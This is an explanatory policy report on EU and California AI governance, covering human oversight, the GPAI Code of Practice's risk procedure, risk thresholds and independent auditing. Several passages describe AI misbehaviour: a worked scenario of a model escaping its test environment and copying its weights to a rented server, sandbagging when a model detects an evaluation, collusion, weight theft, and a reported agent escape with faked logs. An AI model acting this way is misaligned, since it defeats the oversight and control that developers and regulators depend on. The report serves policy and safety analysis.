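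Green also wants some uses banned regardless of the evidence. In his view, better overseers would not make police facial recognition or predictive policing acceptable, because critics object to the surveillance itself. Good oversight could do harm by making such systems look legitimate.

Green accepts that some decisions need little human involvement. If a trustworthy algorithm applies a fixed rule that requires no judgement, adding people may make the decisions worse. Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system, but the oversight must suit the context, which leaves room for it to be light.

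Requiring proof that human oversight works raises the question of what the human is supposed to improve. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most professionals would have earned more by following either model every time. The generic models were also more accurate in the team's checks, at 91–92% against 84.5% for the fair ones. An overseer who resisted the generic model's bias might therefore have made less accurate predictions while doing what the Act intends. Whoever designs the test has to choose between accuracy and resisting bias, which is a legal and political decision.

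Green's method also has a practical weakness. He suggests starting with quick online experiments on ordinary people and then testing practitioners. The survey of automation bias studies suggests that online workers may fail where professionals would succeed, so the practitioners' results should count for much more. But tests on practitioners cost more, and a hospital or small bank could not easily run its own.

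Others value human involvement for reasons that such experiments do not measure. The legal analysis *Better together* connects oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. Someone refused a loan may want a person to hear the case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for a right to be heard, but a weaker one for telling the public that a human makes the system safe. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that one purpose of oversight under the Act is to build trust and encourage people to adopt AI. That trust is misplaced if the overseer cannot catch errors.

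Sterz and colleagues think that lawmakers should keep human oversight even though it often fails, and that any law requiring it should say what would make it work. A test could measure oversight against their conditions, but they do not say how much effectiveness is enough.

### The overseer who takes the blame

Green also objects that a human overseer protects the people who chose the system from blame. In the first known American case of its kind, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, which the chief called "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have done better, but holds the chief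 and the companies more responsible because they put a tool with that record into use.

Sterz et al. hold that overseers are morally responsible only if they have enough power, knowledge and self-control. A loan officer with ten seconds for each application and no information about the software's error rate would not meet this standard. Sterz and colleagues caution that their account is not a template for legal responsibility, and the Act does not provide one either. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not settle how doctors and AI systems share responsibility when a diagnosis harms a patient.

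Fear of blame can also affect how people oversee AI. Sterz and colleagues warn that if staff must file a report whenever they overrule the system, some will let a wrong output stand because they doubt they could justify changing it. The medical paper suggests that doctors should also have to explicitly confirm on the record each AI recommendation they accept, which would make accepting one take some effort too.

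## The EU Code of Practice and the assessment of risk

Article 14 covers AI systems with a known use, such as scoring loan applicants. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it, so Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It gives little detail on how to do this. A Code of Practice that outside experts wrote for the EU in 2024 and 2025 provides more.

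### Who wrote the Code

The European AI Office called for participants in July 2024, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part. They joined four working groups, which BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists as transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and internal risk management. The Office chose the groups' chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. According to Lacourt, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, it selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, and sought a balance of regions and genders.

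Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, and Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford and former member of the European Parliament, led the work on internal risk management. The leaders were not all academics, and in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe themselves as "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking".

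Several also worked on other questions in AI law, before or afterwards. Vice-chair Marta Ziosi later co-wrote the Carnegie report on California's SB 53. Markus Anderljung, of the research organisation GovAI, had just co-written a paper on how much AI risk is acceptable. Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

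The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024, and Oliver, Peukert and colleagues told participants that written comments were due by 28 November. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) announced the next draft on 19 December. Comments on a third draft were due by 30 March 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July. Developers also had separate workshops.

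Experts wrote the text of the EU Code of Practice, and officials then decided whether to endorse it, whereas in California a panel advised legislators, who decided what to enact.

### Legal status

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories gain legal certainty and have less paperwork. But the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Only a harmonised standard, once one exists, will carry the stronger presumption of compliance.

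The Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but no Chinese company. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that do not sign must prove compliance in other ways, and the Commission has said it will check them more strictly, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats.

The safety chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk, usually those above the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Their legal duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

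### The procedure, worked through for loss of control

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require each signatory to write a safety framework before it releases a model. The framework sets out how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and estimates when its models will reach the next level of risk. The company then carries out a full assessment of the model in four steps:

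1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The provider reports the results of each full risk assessment to the AI Office. Between these assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

Under the Code, a company preparing to release a model that writes and runs software has some discretion over which risks to treat as systemic, but four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The company must write scenarios for each risk. In a loss-of-control scenario, the model might escape its test environment, copy its weights to a rented server and continue working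 there.

The Code lists features of a model that could make such an escape more likely. They include abilities, such as copying itself or recognising when it is being evaluated, and tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals or colluding with other models. The company must also consider the circumstances, such as which tools the model can use and how closely people supervise it.

The analysis starts with information that does not depend on the new model, such as incident records, which would include the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The company then evaluates the model. Its tests must be free of errors that distort the result, such as test answers leaking into the training data. The results must indicate how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.

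For loss of control, the hardest requirement to meet is predicting behaviour outside the test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. The Code's definition of deception includes deliberately doing badly when an evaluation is detected, and testers must use the best available techniques to prevent this. They also need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible and, where available, to its written reasoning. They must have enough time as well, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already assessed as safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators without success.

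The company next estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may use a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares its results with tiers that it defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The Code does not supply any figures. In an invented example, a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards before release if it escapes from a standard test environment in 40% or more of attempts. A new model that escapes in 34% of attempts is below that limit. But the Code also requires a safety margin, because testing may not have revealed everything the model can do. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the limit falls to 30%, and the company cannot release the model until it strengthens the safeguards.

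The company could then give access only to vetted customers, monitor the model's output or strengthen the test environment. The Code's security rules treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, alongside spies and disgruntled employees, so they cover a model that tries to steal its own weights or sabotage the company's work. The company must check whether its safeguards work under attack, then repeat the assessment.

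Finally, the provider writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must contain all relevant evaluation results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. The public receives at most a summary.

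### Who judges the evidence

The company makes the first judgement of risk, and the Code divides responsibility within the company. A board committee or similar body oversees the process. The executives who run research or products manage the risks they create, but another executive who is not responsible for those activities must monitor the risks. Auditors check that the arrangement works.

These roles resemble those in other safety-critical industries. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) combines that comparison with the methods lawyers use to interpret a statute, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. It turns the result into a checklist for developers.

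Outside evaluators supply evidence but have no veto, and the company only has to explain whether and how their work affected its decision. The AI Office does not license models either. It normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, but may allow up to 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report. If the Office is not satisfied, it can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or request changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

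Judging such a report takes technical knowledge. The Office can consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Office enforces the rules using companies' own definitions of safety, which are hard to compare. Each company decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them.

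In the example above, another company could set its limit at 60% instead of 40% and give reasons that sound just as good. However, the criticism is overstated when applied to signatories. They must justify their criteria in the framework, which the Office sees without redactions, and keep a record of their key decisions in case the Office asks for it. The Office can therefore see many of the choices, but it has no common scale for comparing them, and outsiders see much less.

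### The Code in use in 2026

The AI Office chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. CADE reports that at one meeting signatories considered how to forecast when models will reach higher levels of capability. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes how, on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how information about a model's real-world use could be used to assess its risks.

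The July meeting also covered "marginal risk" clauses in safety frameworks. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites Anthropic's proposal that a developer could lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capability without them. The reasoning is that the developer's model would then add little to the existing danger. But if every developer measures its risk against the least careful competitor, they can all lower their safeguards together. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the Office accepts such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict conditions on evidence and procedure. The first California panel had also favoured a focus on marginal risk, but measured it against older technologies, not competitors' models.

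Companies and researchers have also put the Code into practice. METR (2025) published a template safety framework based mainly on the safety chapter. Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported OpenAI's account of how its work fits the Code in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, which matches the staged access the Code suggests (Mondaq, *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic said it did this because of the risk of misuse, so it may not have been responding to the Code.

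The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), whose firm represents AI developers, described its approach until then as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed the questions with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

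- how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor models after release

Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Office also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation. Virkkunen said that the models had become so advanced that they were increasingly difficult to assess.

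In an October interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code is more permissive and allows a company to release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

Officials use the requests early in enforcement, before opening formal proceedings, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The requests show what concerns the Office, but not whether it has found any company's assessment inadequate.

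Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It does not have to establish that the model deceived anyone or that a catastrophe became more likely, as it would under SB 53's deception clause. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, but California's emergency office decided that the same event did not require a report.

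### A method from climate science

Under the Code, developers estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lawyers disagree about whether these two estimates are enough to describe a risk. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) criticised a draft of the AI Act for sorting AI systems into categories by technology and area of use. The same software can be harmless in one setting but cause serious harm in another, so fixed categories produce rules that are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient.

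The team of lawyers and philosophers borrowed a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that has four determinants of risk. The damage from a flood, for example, depends on the height of the water (hazard), how many people live nearby (exposure), how well their houses withstand flooding (vulnerability) and how quickly help arrives (response).

Suppose a city uses software to look for fraud in benefit claims. The hazard is that the software wrongly flags an honest claimant and the city stops the payment. Exposure is the number of claimants the software checks. Vulnerability depends on how many of them have no savings, and response depends on how quickly a claimant can get the payment restored. The same error rate does much more damage in a city where an appeal takes six months than in one where it takes two days. Novelli and colleagues also consider what drives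 each determinant and how the risk combines with outside risks, such as a rise in rents.

They then apply a proportionality test from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, to check that the rules meant to reduce a risk do not themselves do disproportionate harm. They describe Alexy's "weight formula" as a promising basis for assessing effects on fundamental rights. It compares two values, i and j:

weight = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

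I is how seriously a decision would affect the value, W is the value's importance in the abstract, and R is how reliable the evidence is. Alexy scores a light effect as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. He scores reliable evidence as 1, plausible evidence as ½ and weaker evidence as ¼.

The city might consider requiring a caseworker to review every flagged claim before a payment stops. Without this rule, claimants could suffer a serious loss (4), though the evidence that this would happen often is only plausible (½). The rule would slightly slow the fight against fraud (1), and this is certain (1). If both values matter equally in the abstract, the result is (4 × ½) / (1 × 1) = 2, which is above 1, so the rule is justified. If the evidence of harm were weaker (¼), the result would be 1 and the formula would not settle the question.

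The numbers in this calculation are judgements, and another lawyer could call the harm moderate. But the formula makes such a disagreement easy to locate because each judgement enters it separately.

Novelli and colleagues suggest that companies could use their method to carry out the risk management that Article 9 of the Act requires, or to dispute a high-risk classification. The Code also lists the number of users and the vulnerability of the affected environment as sources of risk, but that does not show that its drafters used the paper.

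### What multiplication hides

*Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, examines the same conflict from both disciplines. Its summary argues, as Gasiola and colleagues do, that turning a risk to a fundamental right into a number requires defining its probability, its severity and how to combine them. Each choice can change a system's category, and therefore the rules that apply to it.

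The benefits software can illustrate what gets lost. Suppose that the city has 10,000 claimants and can choose between two programs. Each would wrongly stop 100 payments a year, so the probability for an average claimant is 1%. An official rates the severity of a stopped payment as 5. The expected harm is then the same for both:

10,000 × 0.01 × 5 = 500

The first program spreads its errors evenly. With the second, 90 of the 100 errors affect an ethnic minority of 1,000 people. Members of the minority have a 9% chance of losing a payment to an error, 81 times the chance for everyone else (about 0.11%). A lawyer would see evidence of discrimination only in the second program, but both programs have the same total of 500.

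The official could reveal the problem by calculating a separate figure for each group, and nobody could prove the difference without counting the errors. But someone first has to decide which groups to compare, and anti-discrimination law helps with that decision.

Putting a price on the harm creates another problem. If the city values each of the 100 wrongly stopped payments at €400, the errors cost €40,000 a year. If the program saves €100,000 a year in staff time, it appears to be worth €60,000, but the people who lost their payments receive none of that money. The calculation also leaves out two questions a court would ask, which are whether the city could have detected fraud in a less harmful way and whether each person had a fair chance to object.

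The Karlsruhe and Carnegie Mellon researchers also warn of risk hacking if companies choose the method of measurement, though they do not reject measurement itself. The Code partly reduces this danger, because a company cannot use its own risk estimate to exclude any of the safety chapter's four compulsory risks. The company can still choose how to estimate risk and set the risk tiers.

### Should there be a numerical limit?

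Some industries set a numerical limit on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Novelli and colleagues compare the AI Act's categories to these ranges.

Leonie Koessler, who co-wrote the paper on compute thresholds, examined whether AI developers should use risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), with Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as escape from a test environment, while a risk threshold states how much harm is too much. For example, a risk threshold might prohibit a model from adding more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals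 cause a certain amount of damage.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they address harm directly, but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk thresholds could play a more direct role if risk estimates improve. The paper also recommends that regulators explore risk thresholds, since regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk society should accept.

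Their method could give the company in the earlier example a reason for its 40% limit. Suppose that it accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an escaped model will cause more than €1 billion in damage. It estimates a 50% chance that the model will try to escape during the year, a 1% chance that people will fail to contain an escape, and a 5% chance that an uncontained model will then do that much damage. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds:

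0.5 × s × 0.01 × 0.05 ≤ 0.0001, so s ≤ 0.4

The limit is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If people failed to contain 5% of escapes instead of 1%, the limit would fall from 40% to 8%.

Many evaluators distrust such calculations because their inputs are hard to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that people would contain at least 99% of escapes, the company would need about 300 realistic drills in a row without a failure. Making the drills realistic would be difficult because such an escape may never have happened before and the model might recognise the exercise. The chance that a model will try to escape is even harder to estimate.

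Mengesha objects more broadly to planning based on forecasts, because people who disagree about the probabilities may fail to agree on any action, and people who trust a wrong forecast may be unprepared. Mengesha cites Lukošiūtė and Swanda's finding that even sophisticated capability evaluations do not capture how risks develop in the real world. In experiments based on climate negotiations, players stopped cooperating when they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay. Mengesha proposes a registry in which laboratories, cloud providers and governments would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. The registry would not help a company decide whether to release a model, but it would be useful if the company's estimate proved wrong.

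The Code largely follows the approach that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend. Companies must estimate risk, but they define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add risk estimates to them. Anderljung was a vice-chair during the drafting, so the paper could have influenced the text directly. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also built capability thresholds into their own policies, and the drafters could have taken the idea from them. The Code departs from the paper's view of legitimacy by leaving companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

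Many lawyers would object to a numerical limit even if the estimates were perfect. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any restriction of a right must be proportionate and respect the essence of that right, so a benefit to thousands of people cannot justify destroying the core of one person's right. Lawyers also want to know who chose the limit and whether the people at risk could challenge it. Some lawyers do use numbers, as Novelli and colleagues do with Alexy's formula, but they use them to compare the reasons for and against a restriction, not to add up gains and losses across a population.

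The two objections apply to different kinds of harm. A catastrophic loss of control would kill people, and regulators already set numerical limits on the risk of death, so the main obstacle to setting one here is the lack of evidence. The evidence on rights is often better, because an agency can count its wrong decisions, but the law restricts how far the agency may trade one person's loss for another's gain. The Code partly accommodates this difference. Companies must set measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks, including loss of control. For other systemic risks, such as those to privacy or non-discrimination, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

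## Independent verification of AI developers

Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators contribute to a developer's safety assessment, but the developer hires them and makes the decision. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had already proposed giving outsiders more authority. Clark was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, later advised California on its November 2026 recommendations.

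### Regulatory markets

Under the proposal, the government decides what result it wants. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, work out how to achieve it and sell their methods to AI developers as a service. These methods might include monitoring hardware, risk assessment tools or procedures for handling complaints. Developers must buy the service from one of these regulators, but they choose which. The government licenses several private regulators in each field so that they compete, and checks whether they achieve the result.

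Suppose a state decides that AI agents may reach outside systems in no more than one in 10,000 test runs. One licensed regulator installs monitoring software in laboratories, and another sends inspectors. A developer compares the cost and the disruption to its engineers, and picks the software. After a year, the state counts how often agents reached outside systems at the laboratories each regulator oversees. If laboratories using the software have three times the permitted rate, the regulator that supplies it must improve it or lose its licence. Officials never have to write a technical rule about monitoring software, and such a rule might be out of date within months.

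Hadfield and Clark do not want private regulators to compete on how well they achieve public goals. The government has to hold all of them to the same standard, which is hard because a developer that chooses and pays its own regulator has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Accounting has the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. A government can expose a lenient regulator by measuring results, such as the number of escapes in the example. This does not work for catastrophes, because the first one would expose the regulator too late.

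In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in every case, but urge governments to adopt them quickly as one of their options. In the revised version, they note that Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry, called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies.

### How SB 813 changed

The first version of California's SB 813, from 2025, came closest to this approach. According to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year periods. Each organization would have needed a plan for keeping risks acceptable, including the risk that a model acts on its own or escapes. The organizations could have certified models and withdrawn certification from any that no longer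 met their requirements.

By July 2026 the bill gave a new state commission the job of recognising independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for that month's hearing, names the organisation Fathom as the bill's sponsor. It quotes a supporter, the Omidyar Network, as saying that the state would set the outcomes and independent experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them. This is very close to Hadfield and Clark's idea, though that does not prove the drafters worked from their papers.

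The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The final law dropped the commission and gave most of its duties to the Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

| | First version, 2025 | Committee version, July 2026 | Law, September 2026 |
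|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognises the verifiers | Attorney general | New state commission | Government Operations Agency |
| What the verifiers do | Certify models and applications | Assess them against advanced state safety standards | Assess risks and identify the metrics and methods they use |
| What the state writes | Minimum requirements for the verifiers' plans | Two tiers of standards for AI systems | Criteria for the verifiers |
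| Effect in a lawsuit | Courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The enacted law uses private bodies, as Hadfield and Clark's model does, but leaves out most of the rest of that model. The state does not set an outcome, and developers do not have to use a verifier. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

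### Two tiers of auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework", but neither law requires an audit.

AB 1405 creates the lower tier, which is compulsory for auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must tell the agency which standards they apply and the basis for any claims they make about their methods' accuracy. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

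The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes an earlier version of the bill that covered only audits required by state statute. California had no such statute, so auditors would have had nothing to register for. The current, wider definition includes voluntary audits, such as a check on whether OpenAI follows the safety framework it has to publish under SB 53. It is less clear whether the definition includes tests of whether a new model can escape from its test environment, which is the kind of work METR and Apollo Research do.

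SB 813 creates the higher tier, which is voluntary for auditors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency designates an auditor as an IVO if it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the auditor's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The agency must have procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons including misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

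SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gives it until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. Newsom's September order brought both deadlines forward to 2027. According to Mondaq, the criteria are now due by 1 May 2027, so California is unlikely to have any IVOs before the middle of the year.

### How independent the auditors are

AB 1405 has four main rules on conflicts of interest:

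- Auditors may not have an interest in the company that would impair their objectivity, though they may accept a reasonable fee.
- They may not audit their own work.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter they are auditing.
- The people carrying out an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company until it is over.

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but legislators removed that rule, so an auditor can now join the company immediately. After the Enron scandal, Congress adopted a similar one-year rule for senior financial posts at listed companies. Licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

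Under SB 813, an IVO may charge a company market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report. This does not remove the pressure of repeat business, since an IVO that earns half its income from one laboratory knows that a harsh report could lose it the next contract.

An auditor must give the audited company a report that describes each deficiency, suitable ways to address it, and any gaps in the auditor's access. Neither law requires anyone to send that report to the state or publish it. By contrast, a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 315, would require large frontier developers to have an audit every year and publish summaries of the reports, according to the Assembly committee. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency could see the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

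### What an audit is worth in court

Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence normally has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under the first version of SB 813, if a private body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care. The injured person would have had to overcome that presumption with evidence, most of which the developer would have held.

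The enacted law has a weaker clause, which makes an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Mondaq's lawyers find the clause's exact meaning unclear, but think courts may count an audit in a company's favour.

The clause refers only to whether an audit took place, so a developer could cite one that found a dozen faults. The injured person could then ask the court for the report, which would have to list those faults. Because an audit can help either side, a company that expects bad findings has a reason not to commission one.

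### Making audits compulsory

In 2025 the first California panel called third-party assessment "essential". Lawmakers had already tried to require it. One version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor each year and send the results to the attorney general. According to the California Assembly analysis, a later version delayed the audits until 2030, and the Legislature then dropped them to address opponents' concerns. Three other California bills from 2025, on medical AI and chatbots, also lost their audit requirements.

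SB 813 and AB 1405 therefore establish who can do the work without requiring any company to use them. The November 2026 recommendations from the Governor of California would add that requirement, along with baseline standards set by the state. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. The recommendations would restore the government-set goals and the duty to use a verifier that are missing from SB 813. Because Hadfield advised the agency, her influence on the recommendations is easier to trace than any influence she had on the original bill.

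The recommendations also ask the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an evaluator can depend on the company it examines. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to run a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including the faked activity logs. An organisation that could not afford the credits would have had to accept OpenAI's help or give up the work.

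A simple calculation shows what assignment by the state could change. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and each has an 80% chance of failing a model with a serious fault. If the state picks one, the faulty model passes 20% of the time. If the developer can go from one to the next until one of them passes the model, the chance of success is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The figure assumes that the five verifiers judge independently. In practice they would share some methods and tend to miss the same faults, which would lower the figure. But a developer that knows which verifier is most lenient does not need five attempts, and neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 would require it to disclose failed attempts.

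Assignment does not settle who pays the evaluators. The November report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, the state's public computing cluster. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists, proposes a national clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. The Federation argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they have selected. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, which the Assembly committee quotes, includes paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund. With a pooled fund, a laboratory could not punish a critical evaluator by withdrawing its fee.

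### Access without a law

An auditor also needs enough access to reach a conclusion. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Several researchers told reporters that the access fell well short of the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

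Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said its assessors must inform OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list, which might deter employees with doubts about a model from contacting them.

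OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects assessors' access to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The lack of standards is a fair point, and it is a reason for the state to write them. Until it does, the company being assessed decides what the assessor sees, even though it has an interest in a favourable assessment.

### The patchwork objection and Congress

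Technology companies have two main objections to state audit rules. The first is that there are too few auditors. In a letter opposing AB 1405, four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources. The Assembly committee treated the letter as a reason to build a framework for auditors first. The objection is somewhat circular, because few people will set up auditing firms while no company has to hire one.

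The second objection is fragmentation. TechNet pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that developers could face several sets of "best practices" that are technically incompatible. The objection is weaker against SB 813 as enacted, because TechNet was responding to an advanced safety standard in the July version that is not in the final law. It would become stronger again if California set baseline standards, as the November report recommends. Hadfield and Clark's model partly answers the objection, because private regulators could adapt their services to each government's requirements and spare developers some of that work, but even a good private regulator could not satisfy two states with contradictory requirements.

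A federal system would avoid the problem. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill under which a federal centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Large frontier developers would hire an IVO to audit them twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The centre would review the audit results and could refer matters to the attorney general for enforcement. Because developers would choose their own IVO, the federal system would need the same safeguards against leniency as California's.

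In July, six House members from both parties proposed a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that, under the bill, the Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors and create a post to oversee AI security.

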